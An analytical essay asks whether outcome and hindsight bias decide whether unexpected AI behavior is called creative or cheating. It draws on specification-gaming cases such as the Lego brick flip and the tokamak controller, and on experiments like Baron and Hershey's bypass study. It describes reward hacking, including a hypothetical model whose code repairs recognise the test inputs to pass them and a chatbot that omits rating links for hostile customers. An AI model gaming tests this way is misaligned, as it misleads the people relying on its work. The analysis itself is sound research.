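# Hindsight and outcome bias in calling unexpected AI behavior ingenious or cheating

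## The claim and the terms it uses

Machine learning systems sometimes reach a goal by a route that nobody expected. People tend to call such behavior either creative or cheating, and their choice may depend less on what the system did than on whether they welcomed the result. Psychologists have studied two similar errors in how people judge one another. Outcome bias is rating a decision by how it turned out, and hindsight bias is thinking, once something has happened, that it was easy to see coming. How far either bias explains the labels people give to machines is an open question, and so is whether judging a machine by its results is an error.

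A much-repeated example comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017), a paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. The researchers trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts toward the actions that earn more reward. The arm didn't learn the task when they rewarded only a finished stack, because an arm that starts out moving at random almost never stacks a brick by accident. So they added smaller rewards for progress, giving 0.125 for bringing the fingers close to the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, compared with 1 for the finished stack.

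They counted the brick as grasped once it was at least 3 cm above the table, which, they wrote, was "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". That depends on where on the brick the height is measured. While they were still developing the reward, one version used the wrong reference point, and the arm learned to flip the brick over. *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind essay by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), identifies that point as the brick's bottom face. Flipping the brick put this face on top, so the arm collected the grasping reward without grasping anything.

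The designers had, in effect, specified that one face of the brick should be high off the table. They wanted the arm to grip the brick and lift it toward the top of the other brick, but the arm flipped it upside down instead. They listed the flip among several "unexpected failure cases" and went on to train arms that stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

Suppose the laboratory had a use for upturned bricks, perhaps because a machine further down the line prints something on the underside. If the arm, the reward and the motion were all unchanged, turning a brick over without grasping it would be a neat trick, and a paper might well present it as one.

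Something close to this has happened. In *Learning to Grasp the Ungraspable with Emergent Extrinsic Dexterity*, Zhou and Held (2022) wanted a robot with a simple gripper to pick up flat objects, such as a cereal box lying on its side, by an edge that the table blocks. The arm learned to push the object against the wall of its bin, tip it up and then grasp it, although no term in the reward mentioned walls or tipping. This worked 78% of the time on a physical robot. Zhou and Held call the behavior "emergent" and make it the focus of their paper, whereas the designers of the robot that flipped a Lego brick reported the flip as a failure. Someone might suspect from this contrast that results decide the label, but the two cases differ too much to confirm it. Zhou and Held put the object in a bin so that there would be a wall to use, and the tipping led to the grasp they wanted, while the Lego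 flip took the place of the grasp.

### Optimizers, specifications and exploits

An optimizer is a process that searches for whatever scores highest on a given objective. Machine learning is one example, and simulated evolution, which repeatedly varies a population of candidate designs and keeps the best, is another. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) has a stricter definition, on which the system must run the search internally and contain an explicit representation of the objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it is no optimizer; the optimizer was the person who searched for a design that would do the job. The Lego case has the same structure. The optimizer was the training algorithm, which searched through possible settings of a neural network, and the arm's behavior was what the search turned up. Someone who says that the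 robot cheated is, in a way, talking about the bottle cap. (A trained network can also run a search of its own, in which case it too is an optimizer.)

The specification is the objective, rules and environment that the designers gave the system. The intended outcome is what they wanted it to achieve, whether or not they wrote it down. For some tasks the two are easy to match. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of policy briefs from Georgetown University's CSET, gives the example of picking out the squares of an image that contain a traffic light. For many others, designers struggle to express what they mean in precise mathematical language. A mismatch can also come from the environment rather than the reward. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which a bug in the simulator's physics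 made possible.

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behavior that satisfies the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome. An exploit is a solution that works only because of a gap or bug in the specification. The Lego flip was both. One can check that it was an exploit by closing the gap and seeing whether the solution still earns reward. If the brick's height were measured at a point that rises only when the arm lifts it, flipping would earn nothing. The box-tipping robot also depended on a feature of its surroundings, since its success rate in simulation fell to 0% when Zhou and Held removed the walls. But that doesn't make its solution an exploit, because they had put the walls there on purpose. How a solution works determines whether it is an exploit, but judging whether it is specification gaming also requires knowing what somebody wanted.

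Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the score is computed, but usage varies. Reports on language models often use the term for specification gaming in general. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) treats the two as closely related but reserves "reward hacking" for attacks on the reward signal or the means of evaluation, such as the tests that check a piece of code. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) separates them by timing, since reward hacking happens in training and specification gaming can happen after release. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes gaming the training signal from breaking the intended constraints of the environment.

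Irpan (2018), a widely read blog post on the troubles of reinforcement learning, says "reward hacking" implies "a clever, out-of-the-box solution" that earns more reward than the answer the designer had in mind. On that reading, the term is partly a compliment, even when used as an accusation. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) acknowledges that there is often "reasonable ambiguity" about whether a strategy counts as reward hacking, so it chooses a separate definition for each task. For chatbots that flatter their users, the broad definition covers any flattery with a motive other than truthfulness, while the narrow one requires the chatbot to sort users by how trusting they are and answer each group differently.

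### What "creative" means

Psychologists have a standard definition of creativity: a creative product is both original and effective. Both halves are necessary. An airplane made of cinder blocks is original, a reinvented wheel is effective, and neither is creative. Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, turn this into a formula,

C = U^α × O^β, with α + β = 1,

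where U is usefulness, O is originality, both run from 0 to 1, and the exponents set how much each one counts. If either is zero, creativity is zero. Give the Lego flip 0.9 for originality and weight the two equally. If nobody has any use for an upturned brick, U is 0 and so is C. If upturned bricks have a modest usefulness of 0.4, C is the square root of 0.36, or 0.6. The arm has made the same motion both times.

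The standard definition of creativity doesn't specify whose use counts, so its apparent support for judging by results doesn't settle the matter. Colin, in *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity*, points out that it leaves open which norms to use in measuring effectiveness and whether a subjective judge has any role. Two people can therefore apply the definition correctly and disagree about the flip, which was perfectly effective by the norm of the reward function but useless by the norm of what the designers wanted.

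Sometimes judges agree on the norms but have to wait to see whether a solution works. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, broke the conventions of the game with a move now known as Move 37, in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. In an interview reprinted by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, recalled that Go players were shocked enough to suspect a mistake by the operator. But "it turned out to be a brilliant move", and he calls it a clear instance of a computer being creative. The move was obviously original when it was played, but its effectiveness became clear only as the game went on. Krakovna and colleagues put Move 37 and the Lego flip at opposite ends of a single spectrum of unexpected solutions.

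Other definitions of creativity would give results more or less weight. Several scholars add surprise as a third criterion. The psychologist Robert Weisberg has argued for defining creativity as intentional novelty, without requiring usefulness. Runco has proposed counting intention and authenticity, and Kim and Runco conclude that under such a rule a purely AI-generated product scores zero, however good it is. This rule doesn't help explain why people call Move 37 creative but not the flipped brick, though it may be a reasonable position on whether machines can be creative.

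### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

Outcome bias means rating the same decision as better or worse because of how it turned out, when the result adds no information about the decision. Suppose the forecast gives a 10% chance of rain, and a man leaves his umbrella at home because he will be carrying shopping. It rains, and his wife, who read the same forecast and agrees that 10% was right, calls the decision stupid. She would not have criticized it if the day had stayed dry.

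This definition needs its clause about information. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, stress that people who take results into account aren't necessarily biased. If a judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result can be fair evidence that the decision-maker ignored a warning. The judge is biased only if the result changes the rating even though the judge already has all the relevant information the decision-maker had.

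Hindsight bias means overestimating, after an event, how predictable it was. For example, when a couple divorces, a friend says she saw it coming, although at the wedding she expected the marriage to last. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) divides the bias into three parts that can occur in any combination: misremembering what one used to think, believing that the event was objectively likely, and overestimating one's own ability to predict it.

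Outcome bias affects how people judge the quality of a decision, and hindsight bias affects how predictable they think the outcome was. Each can occur alone, since the friend at the wedding has not judged anyone's decision and the wife with the umbrella has not changed her mind about the chance of rain. But they often occur together, because a person who comes to believe that rain was likely will also think worse of the decision to leave the umbrella. Baron and Hershey therefore told their participants the probabilities, so that any remaining effect of the outcome had to be direct rather than the result of a changed estimate of the odds.

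Applying the ideas of hindsight and outcome bias to machines takes some care, because an optimizer does not make decisions the way a person does when choosing whether to carry an umbrella. Its designers do, when they choose a reward without knowing what the search will find, and other people can judge that choice fairly or unfairly. But "creative" and "cheating" usually describe the solution, not the designers' choice. Luck also plays a different part. The same decision about an umbrella may be followed by rain or dry weather, but once the search has produced an upturned brick, only whether anybody wants one can vary.

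### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who complain that observers of AI rely on hindsight may be making any of three claims. Each could be true while the others are false.

One form of the claim is that people choose the label according to whether they welcome the result. Establishing this would take an experiment that describes the same behavior under the same specification and changes only whether the result was wanted. A list of admired successes and deplored failures isn't enough, because the behaviors on it differ in other ways too. In a between-subjects design, each participant sees one version of the case. In a within-subjects design, each participant sees all versions and can compare them, which tends to shrink the effect because people remember their earlier answers and repeat them. Even a large effect wouldn't show that the labels are mistaken. If "creative" partly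 means "effective", the word should depend partly on results. A critic would have to show that results also sway judgments that should be independent of them, such as whether the solution relied on a bug.

Another claim is that an exploit looks obvious after the fact, which makes the designers look careless and the optimizer's behavior look less surprising than it was. When Irpan first read about a boat-racing program that collected bonus points instead of finishing the race, he was annoyed because he found the lesson "blindingly obvious". He may well have been right, since he had a lot of experience with misbehaving rewards and the lesson was only that a badly specified reward produces odd behavior, which is much easier to foresee than the particular behavior. But nobody had asked him for a prediction beforehand, and testing the claim requires one. A model for such a test is the psychologist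 Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 work, reprinted in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003), in which people who learned how an event had ended rated that ending as more likely to have happened. A similar test for AI would show one group a specification and ask what an optimizer will do with it, tell a second group about the exploit and ask how likely it had seemed, and compare the answers. Both groups should also rate how careful the designers were.

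The last claim is about which stories get told. If people record and repeat the striking cases and forget the dull ones, even a fair judge will get a false picture of what optimizers do. This selection effect, a distortion that arises because some cases are more likely than others to be recorded, would work in the opposite direction from hindsight. Hearing mostly striking stories makes optimizers in general look more cunning than they are, while hindsight makes an optimizer look less surprising. Irpan, who repeats several such stories secondhand, also writes that reward hacking is the exception and that learning much more often gets stuck in a mediocre habit, like that of a simulated cheetah that learns to move on its back. Dharna and colleagues, whose collection is a sequel to a 2020 archive of anecdotes from digital evolution, say that such accounts circulate mainly as "informal cautionary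 tales or amusing anecdotes".

The stories lack a denominator, the total number of runs or solutions examined, without which a count of exploits gives no rate. In a typical case, Popov and colleagues report how often their arms stacked the bricks after training, but they mention the flip only in part of one sentence and a video clip, and they don't say how many training runs produced it. Testing the claim would require taking every run from some set and labeling each by the same rule. The labels could come from people or from an LLM judge, a language model that reads the record of another model's work and classifies it. One could then compare the resulting rates with the impression that the famous cases leave.

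## When the result should decide the label

There is a simple objection to the charge of bias: the labels themselves refer to results. To call a solution creative is partly to say that it worked, and to call it specification gaming is partly to say that the designers didn't get what they wanted. Someone who checks how things turned out before choosing a label may just be using the words correctly. In steps, the argument goes like this:

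1. Behavior counts as specification gaming only if it misses the intended outcome.
2. A solution counts as creative only if it is effective.
3. Whether a solution missed the intended outcome, and whether it was effective, are facts about its result.
4. Nobody is biased merely for applying a word according to its definition.
5. So people who let the result decide between "creative" and "cheating" are not biased.

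The premise about gaming comes straight from Krakovna and colleagues' definition. Their everyday example is a student who gets the right answers by copying a classmate's homework. The teacher may be delighted with the answers, but the intended outcome was for the student to learn the material, and that didn't happen.

Other researchers leave the outcome out of the definition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* counts an action as gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and the evaluation scores it highly. In one of the paper's tests, a model plays a customer service agent and is instructed to send each customer a link for rating the conversation. A model that is trying to get high ratings tends to leave out the link when the customer is belligerent. The test measures gaming by how much more often the model does this with a belligerent customer than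 with a friendly one, whether or not anyone was worse off. But if "unintended" means only that nobody planned the action, every welcome surprise that scores well counts as gaming. To avoid that, the word has to mean something closer to "contrary to what the developers or users wanted", which makes the label depend on their wishes again, though not necessarily on the result.

Most psychologists accept the premise that creativity requires value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on creativity notes that people often credit Kant with anticipating it in his remark that "there can be original nonsense". Hills and Bird (2018), in *Creativity without Value*, reject the requirement because it is not obvious that creative things are always valuable. Sánchez-Dorado (2020), in *Novel & worthy*, defends it against them. If Hills and Bird are right, the robot arm that flipped its Lego brick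 may have been creative whether or not anyone wanted the brick upside down, and half of the argument from definition fails.

Even if both definitions stand, the argument goes wrong in the step about results. Someone can be pleased with a result that the designers didn't intend. If the laboratory finds a use for upturned bricks, the arm still hasn't stacked anything. The flip is still specification gaming by Krakovna and colleagues' definition, though now a welcome case of it. A judge applying that definition can compare the result with the intention, but she can't change the label because she likes the result.

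The conclusion also uses the word "cheating", which appears in none of the premises. That word is older and vaguer than "specification gaming", and in ordinary use it mostly describes how someone did a task. A student who copies his neighbor's wrong answers has cheated, although he gained nothing. The argument from definition therefore supports the label "specification gaming" fairly well but supports "cheating" only weakly.

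### Two purposes, two labels

A better defense of judging by results is that people want different things from an AI system. Krakovna and colleagues describe two perspectives on specification gaming. Researchers who test learning algorithms on Atari games want to know how well an algorithm achieves whatever objective it is given, so it doesn't matter to them whether it uses a loophole. An exploit is even "a good sign", since the algorithm has found a novel way to reach the objective. For someone who wants Lego bricks stacked, the same ingenuity is a problem. Krakovna and colleagues attribute that problem to the specification, not the algorithm, and warn that better algorithms can make it worse. When a specification is slightly wrong, a weak algorithm may end up near the intended solution because it misses an intricate loophole that a stronger one would find.

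Both verdicts can be true of the same behavior. Suppose a company hires a woman to try to break into its offices, and she gets in by following an employee through the back door. She has done excellent work if the company wanted to know whether a stranger could get inside, but she has told it nothing if it wanted to know whether the new lock on the front door holds.

Researchers on human and animal creativity also judge by more than one standard. Colin compares Betty, a New Caledonian crow who made a tool to reach food, with Vincent van Gogh. Betty had never made such a tool or seen another crow make one, and it got her the food, so she was creative by the standard of her own experience and goal. People measure Van Gogh against the history of art and the taste of present-day critics. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi even says that Van Gogh's creativity came into being when enough art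 experts felt that his paintings had something important to contribute. On this view, Van Gogh became creative after his death, although his paintings had not changed.

The defense works only if people decide on the purpose before they see the result. A researcher who is testing algorithms should be as impressed by a loophole that ruins her demonstration as by one that makes a charming video. If she talks about the algorithm's power when she likes the result and the task's needs when she doesn't, she is choosing the purpose, and therefore the label, to fit the result. One can guard against this by asking people what they want from the system before they see what it did.

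Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum between the Lego flip and Move 37, and write that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them". A solution's position depends on how correct the specification was, so in principle one could place it by examining the specification and ignoring how anyone felt about the result. In practice, designers often discover that a specification is wrong only when an optimizer finds a solution they don't want. Dharna and colleagues note that optimization itself "does not distinguish between a brilliant insight and a clever loophole".

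No objective line separates ingenuity from cheating, but the labels aren't arbitrary, because people can disagree about borderline cases and still agree about clear ones. For solutions near the middle of the spectrum, where the specification was partly right, the facts leave a judge a good deal of freedom, so a pleasant or unpleasant result can influence her decision most.

### Three uses of a result

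A result can affect a label without bias if it is part of what the word means or is evidence about something the judge could not observe. There is a bias only when the result sways a judge who already knows everything relevant.

Whether an operation was "successful" depends on how the patient did, because the word describes a result. Kneer and Skoczen, in *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, argue that the ordinary concept of deserved punishment also depends on results, because people who compare two equally careless agents side by side mostly rate them as equally negligent but still tend to punish the one who caused harm more harshly than the other. "Effective" depends on the result too, but "relied on a bug" doesn't. The student with the wrong answers suggests that "cheating" doesn't either, but asking people to compare two cases that differ only in their results would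 give better evidence than one example.

Results are useful evidence when the process is hidden. Baron and Hershey remark that if people know only that a decision ended in something like a space shuttle accident, they can reasonably start from the hypothesis that somebody decided badly. They add that outcomes are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators.

Consider a company that uses a language model to repair its software. Some of the repairs take a form that nobody expected, and the managers never read the code. They see only whether customers complain afterward. Let 30% of these surprising repairs be shortcuts, which pass the company's tests without fixing the fault. Complaints follow 80% of the shortcuts and 10% of the sound repairs. (All of these numbers are invented.) Out of 1,000 surprising repairs, 300 are shortcuts, and 240 of those lead to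 complaints. The other 700 are sound, and 70 of those lead to complaints. A shortcut is therefore behind 240 of the 310 complaints:

P(shortcut | bad result) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 0.77.

A complaint raises the probability of a shortcut from 30% to about 77%, and the absence of complaints lowers it to about 9%, or 60 out of 690. A manager is therefore right to become suspicious when customers complain, but she would be wrong to take a complaint as proof, since nearly a quarter of the repairs that draw complaints are sound. The strength of this evidence also depends on how much the two complaint rates differ. If customers disliked change so much that they complained about 60% of sound repairs, a complaint would raise the probability of a shortcut only to 36%.

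Now let an engineer read the full record, including the code, the tests and every step the model took, and let her also know what the company wanted. She finds that the repair recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers without calculating anything. For her the probability of a shortcut is 100%, and satisfied customers can't bring it down. If no customer ever enters anything outside the tests, all she learns is that the company was lucky. For a judge in her position,

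P(shortcut | record, result) = P(shortcut | record).

If she nevertheless calls the repair ingenious when nobody complains and a cheat when somebody does, the result has contaminated her judgment.

The record has to be full. If she has read most of it and still thinks there is a 5% chance that the repair is a shortcut, and the original complaint rates still apply, a complaint should raise that to about 30%. A small, reasonable doubt can therefore justify a large change of mind. This fits a study of performance appraisal by Fisher et al., which used a bankruptcy prediction task. Knowing the outcome had less effect on evaluations when the evaluators could observe how the other person had reached a decision.

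Judges can often get closer to a full record with a machine than with a person, because they can rerun the system under altered conditions. This helps even when the accusation of cheating concerns what the system was aiming at. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of intention that applies to AI systems. Roughly, an agent that takes an action intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would make that other action just as good for the agent. In one example, a robotic surgeon operates on a patient who would certainly die without surgery, and the patient dies anyway. The robot did not intend the death, because withholding surgery would also have guaranteed it but would not have been as good for the robot.

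The same reasoning applies to the Lego arm. If the experimenters raised the bottom of the brick while the arm stayed still, and staying still then earned just as much reward, the arm's goal was the raised face. Whether upturned bricks are useful doesn't affect the answer.

### A test for bias

These distinctions show what an experiment on the labels has to hold fixed. Write down the behavior B, the specification S, the designers' stated intention I and all the information K that the judges receive. Keep these the same for everyone. Then tell half of the judges, at random, that the result was welcome, tell the other half that it was unwelcome, and compare how often each group chooses the word "cheating":

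Δ = P("cheating" | B, S, I, K, unwelcome) − P("cheating" | B, S, I, K, welcome).

If the result has no influence, Δ is zero, apart from chance variation. If 60% of people say "cheating" after an unwelcome result and 40% say it after a welcome one, Δ is 20 percentage points.

The experimenter should keep the intended outcome the same in both versions, because a judge who follows the definition of specification gaming ought to answer differently depending on whether it occurred. In the Lego example, she should tell both groups the same thing about whether the brick ended up on top of the other, but she could vary whether another laboratory turned out to need upturned bricks. In the software example, the company wanted a program that works on every input. A repair that only recognizes the tests fails that aim whether or not a customer happens to type in something the tests didn't cover, so the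 experimenter can vary whether one does.

Participants also have to believe what they read. Baron and Hershey say the participants in their own experiments may not have fully believed what they were told about the decision-maker's knowledge. They would still call the resulting judgments biased if participants had no good reason for their doubt. That seems right, but it is a different mistake from calling a known shortcut creative because it worked. An experimenter can tell the two apart by also asking participants how likely it is that the solution depended on a gap in the specification. If the groups agree about that but disagree about "cheating", doubts about the record aren't the explanation.

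A large Δ might not be a bias. Hershey and Baron argued in 1992 that research on judgment by outcomes had failed to establish that such judgment is a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism rested on a fallacy, and that one can study how people judge by outcomes without first deciding whether they are wrong to do so. Δ is useful for that kind of study because it measures how much the label depends on the result. If participants say, when asked, that the result should make no difference, their answer may be a reason to call that dependence an error.

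### Intentions that change after the result

The test holds the stated intention fixed, but outside an experiment designers seldom write down everything they want. When a system surprises them, they have to say what they intended after they know what happened. They can call almost any surprise gaming by adding a requirement that it broke, or call it a success by describing the goal more broadly. For example, researchers who find a buyer for upturned bricks may come to believe they were always interested in handling bricks in general. They may believe this sincerely, because misremembering what one used to think is a common form of hindsight bias.

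But a requirement may have existed all along even if nobody stated it. Dharna and colleagues describe a neural network that researchers trained to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field. The controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the project's physicists had thought impossible. It used coils meant for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. Martin Riedmiller, one of the lead researchers, recalled that the physicists agreed the strategy was new but asked the team not to use it again, because they feared it would eventually break the machine. The team then retrained the controller without those coils.

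The controller achieved its stated goal, a stable plasma. Its only failure was straining the machine, which nobody had told it to avoid. The physicists probably didn't invent this requirement after seeing what the controller did, because according to Riedmiller, a human engineer would never have used those coils for stability, knowing that it was mechanically a bad idea. People already built controllers to meet the requirement, so it is fair to count it as part of what they intended.

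Many cases will be harder than this one. Krakovna and colleagues note that the false assumptions in a specification are often "details that simply never occurred to the designer". If nobody thought of a detail, the designers may have had no intention about it. One can ask what they would have said if asked in advance, but they now know the result, so they are the wrong people to answer. Colleagues who know the field but not the result would be better. If most of them object to the solution when they see it described as a proposal, the objection probably doesn't come from hindsight.

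Researchers can avoid the problem by deciding beforehand where the specification and the intention will differ. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) observes that people have mostly cataloged specification gaming after finding that a system had discovered a shortcut. Its own experiment uses a simulated cleaning task with a known gap between the reward and the true goal, so nobody can redefine the intention later, and researchers can measure exactly how a remedy affects that gap. However, researchers already know about a gap they built themselves, and people argue over "creative" and "cheating" mostly when a system finds something that nobody had thought of.

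A result can also affect the label by changing what people think the designers intended. Δ misses this effect when the experiment states the intention, because participants have no chance to reinterpret it. A second version could leave the intention vague and ask participants what they think the designers wanted. If those who hear of an unwelcome result describe a stricter goal than those who hear of a welcome one, the result has changed the standard they judge by as well as the label they choose.

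### Can results change blame?

Some philosophers would say that a result can matter even when the judge knows everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes a conflict that Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made famous in the 1970s. Most people find it obvious that a person deserves blame only for what she can control. Yet if two otherwise conscientious drivers forget to have their brakes checked, and both sets fail, people tend to blame the driver who finds a child in the road more than the one whose road is empty. Williams introduced the term "moral luck" for this, and Nagel defined it by cases in which people still judge someone morally even though a significant aspect of what he does depends on factors beyond his control.

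Companies that build AI systems can be lucky or unlucky in the same way. Two firms might release robots with the same badly specified reward after the same inadequate checks. Both robots learn the same shortcut, which does no harm in the first firm's warehouse but injures a worker in the second's. If moral luck is real, the second firm is more to blame, and an observer who blames it more isn't making a mistake, however much she knows.

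One reply is that results affect blame only as evidence. People seldom know exactly what someone intended or how careful she was, so they infer it from what happened, as the managers who never read the code did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, defenders of this view hold that people who knew two agents had identical intentions and commitment would no longer be inclined to treat the two differently. Michael Zimmerman replies instead that a person can be responsible for more things without being more blameworthy. On his view, the firm whose robot injured someone is also responsible for the injury, but it is no more blameworthy than the other firm.

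Neither reply quite covers the kind of regret that Williams described. A truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will feel a regret that a bystander won't, and may want to do something for the family. Other people would think less of him if he didn't. Some philosophers conclude that this explains the whole difference between lucky and unlucky agents, so the unlucky firm should apologize and pay compensation but is no guiltier than the lucky one. Critics answer that people expect the unlucky driver to feel worse and also think he is more blameworthy.

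The dispute over moral luck is about blame, which here falls on the firms, while "creative" and "cheating" usually describe what the machine did. Someone who fully accepts moral luck has a reason to blame the unlucky firm more than the lucky one, but no reason to say that the unlucky firm's robot cheated and the other was creative when both used the same shortcut.

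## Experiments on judging people once the result is known

Most experiments on how results affect judgment are about people who took a risk, often doctors. The experimenters change only the outcome and keep the decision and the odds fixed. A test of when people call behavior "creative" or "cheating" would need a similar design. But participants in the existing experiments usually rate how good a decision was or how much blame someone deserves, and hardly any of the stories involve a loophole.

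### The bypass operation

The best-known story comes from Baron and Hershey's 1988 paper. A 55-year-old man has a heart condition, and chest pain has forced him to give up work he enjoys. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version of the story, and the man dies in the other. Participants rated the decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable) through 0 (both choices equally good) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The instructions reminded them to judge "the quality of thinking that went into" the decision.

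Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions, including two versions of one physician's decision that the experimenters placed far apart in the sequence. The average rating of that decision was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the result was good. In 46% of the comparisons, a student gave both versions the same rating, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer. When the ratings differed, the version with the good result received the higher rating almost five times as often as the other version.

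Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should take the outcome into account. Seven said no and one was unsure. Those seven had still given better ratings to successes. Four of the eight also said they had ignored the outcome, but their ratings showed gaps of 0.29 to 1.43 points.

In a medical case, a death on the operating table might suggest that the doctor had missed something. Another of the experiments therefore used gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel, where the result is no evidence of how well the person was thinking. A man chose between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision to gamble at an average of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the certain $200, they rated that choice at 15.1 when the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 when it would have paid $300.

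Results can even make people prefer the worse decision-maker. In the last experiment, 111 students imagined that another student was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, with $20 each for a red card. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the proportion in the other, the "mystery deck". In one condition, he drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. A red first card was some evidence that the mystery deck had a lot of red cards, so he should have switched only if his first card was black. The student who lost both times had therefore chosen better than the one who won both times. But among the 29 participants who read that he won both times, 13 became more willing to let him choose for them again and one less. Among the 29 who read that he lost both times, three became more willing and 12 less.

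Baron and Hershey's main explanation is that people apply a sensible rule too broadly. A bad result is often a sign of a bad decision, but people use this rule even when they already know everything the decision-maker knew. A result may also draw attention to the arguments on one side, as a death does to the risk of surgery. When participants rated how important each argument was, the outcome shifted their ratings for some kinds of decision but not others, so attention explains at most part of the bias. A few people seemed to treat luck as a skill. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

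### Larger samples

The original bypass study had only twenty students, and each of them saw both endings. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 692 people recruited online, after publicly registering their hypotheses and planned analysis. Each participant read one of four versions, in which either the physician or the patient made the decision and the operation either succeeded or failed.

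Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure. For the patient's decision, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. Cohen's d measures the size of such gaps by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The d was 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient. These effects are larger than the corresponding ones in the original experiment, perhaps because participants could not repeat an earlier answer. But they also had to answer a question about whether the operation had succeeded before they could rate anything, which may have drawn more attention to the result.

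The effect appeared even among people who said that results should not count (d = 0.64), but there were only 44 of them, and the plausible range is 0.21 to 1.08. Most participants said that they should take the outcome into account, with the four groups' average answers falling between 4.1 and 4.5 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes".

Most of these participants rejected the rule that outcomes shouldn't matter, which most of Baron and Hershey's students had accepted. That makes it harder to claim that people who judge by results are breaking their own rule. The students may have answered differently because they had seen both endings and could tell why they were being asked. Someone who has read only one story might take "the outcome" to include the possible outcomes that any sensible patient would consider. Oddly, although many participants said the result should matter, only 116 of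 705 mentioned it when they explained their rating.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) included the bypass story in a long survey of 2,058 Americans. Their ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.66 when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when the patient died. When the same people read the same version again some weeks later, the averages were 1.64 and 1.04. The operation carried an 8% risk of death in the version where it succeeded and only 2% in the version where it failed, so people gave the more dangerous decision the better rating. Because the risks differed, the exact effect of the result can't be measured, but the difference probably makes the effect look smaller than it was. Toubia and colleagues also had language models answer as "digital twins" of the participants, and the models rated the decision favorably whether the patient lived or died.

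The effect is not limited to Americans. *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases* (Kakinohana and Pilati, 2023) found outcome bias and three other biases among 409 Brazilians. People who were more prone to one bias were not similarly prone to the others, so outcome bias should not be seen as a symptom of generally poor reasoning.

### Remembering what was predictable

Everyone knows the odds in the bypass story, but nobody can look up the odds that a robot arm will flip a brick over. People have to estimate how foreseeable that was after it has happened, and hindsight bias can distort their estimate.

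In Fischhoff's 1975 experiments, people read accounts of unfamiliar events, including a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. That conflict had four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one. Four groups were each told that a different ending was the true one, and a fifth group was told nothing about the ending. Everyone estimated the probability of all four endings. People tended to rate an ending as more probable if they believed it had happened. MediaCat UK's *I knew it all along*, an article for marketers, puts the average difference at 11%, apparently meaning percentage points. A few of the people who were told an ending gave it a probability of 100%, which nobody in the fifth group did.

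Raising an estimate after the event can be perfectly reasonable. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and repeats this until she has seen two red and two blue. The probability that the next ball will be blue is 50%. If it does turn out blue, she has learned something about the urn and should now think that blue was likelier than she had supposed. If she began by treating every mixture as equally probable, the right figure is

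(3 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 4/7 ≈ 57%.

Perhaps the people who read that the Gurkhas had won were also just learning something about the Gurkhas.

Fischhoff's other two experiments address this objection. He asked people who knew the ending to answer as they would have without knowing it, or to guess what uninformed people would say. They still gave the known ending too high a probability. Anything they had learned about the Gurkhas from the ending should not have affected these answers, because the uninformed group hadn't learned it. Knowing the ending also changed which details of the account people thought were relevant. Fischhoff called this tendency "creeping determinism".

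FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat this work, of which one succeeded and two failed. Chen et al. replicated it in 2021 with 890 participants. Seda et al., whose 2025 attempt failed, concluded that Fischhoff's experiment has "low replicability". It would be rash to assume that the 11-point figure holds generally, though later experiments with different stories have also found that knowing the ending changes people's estimates of probability.

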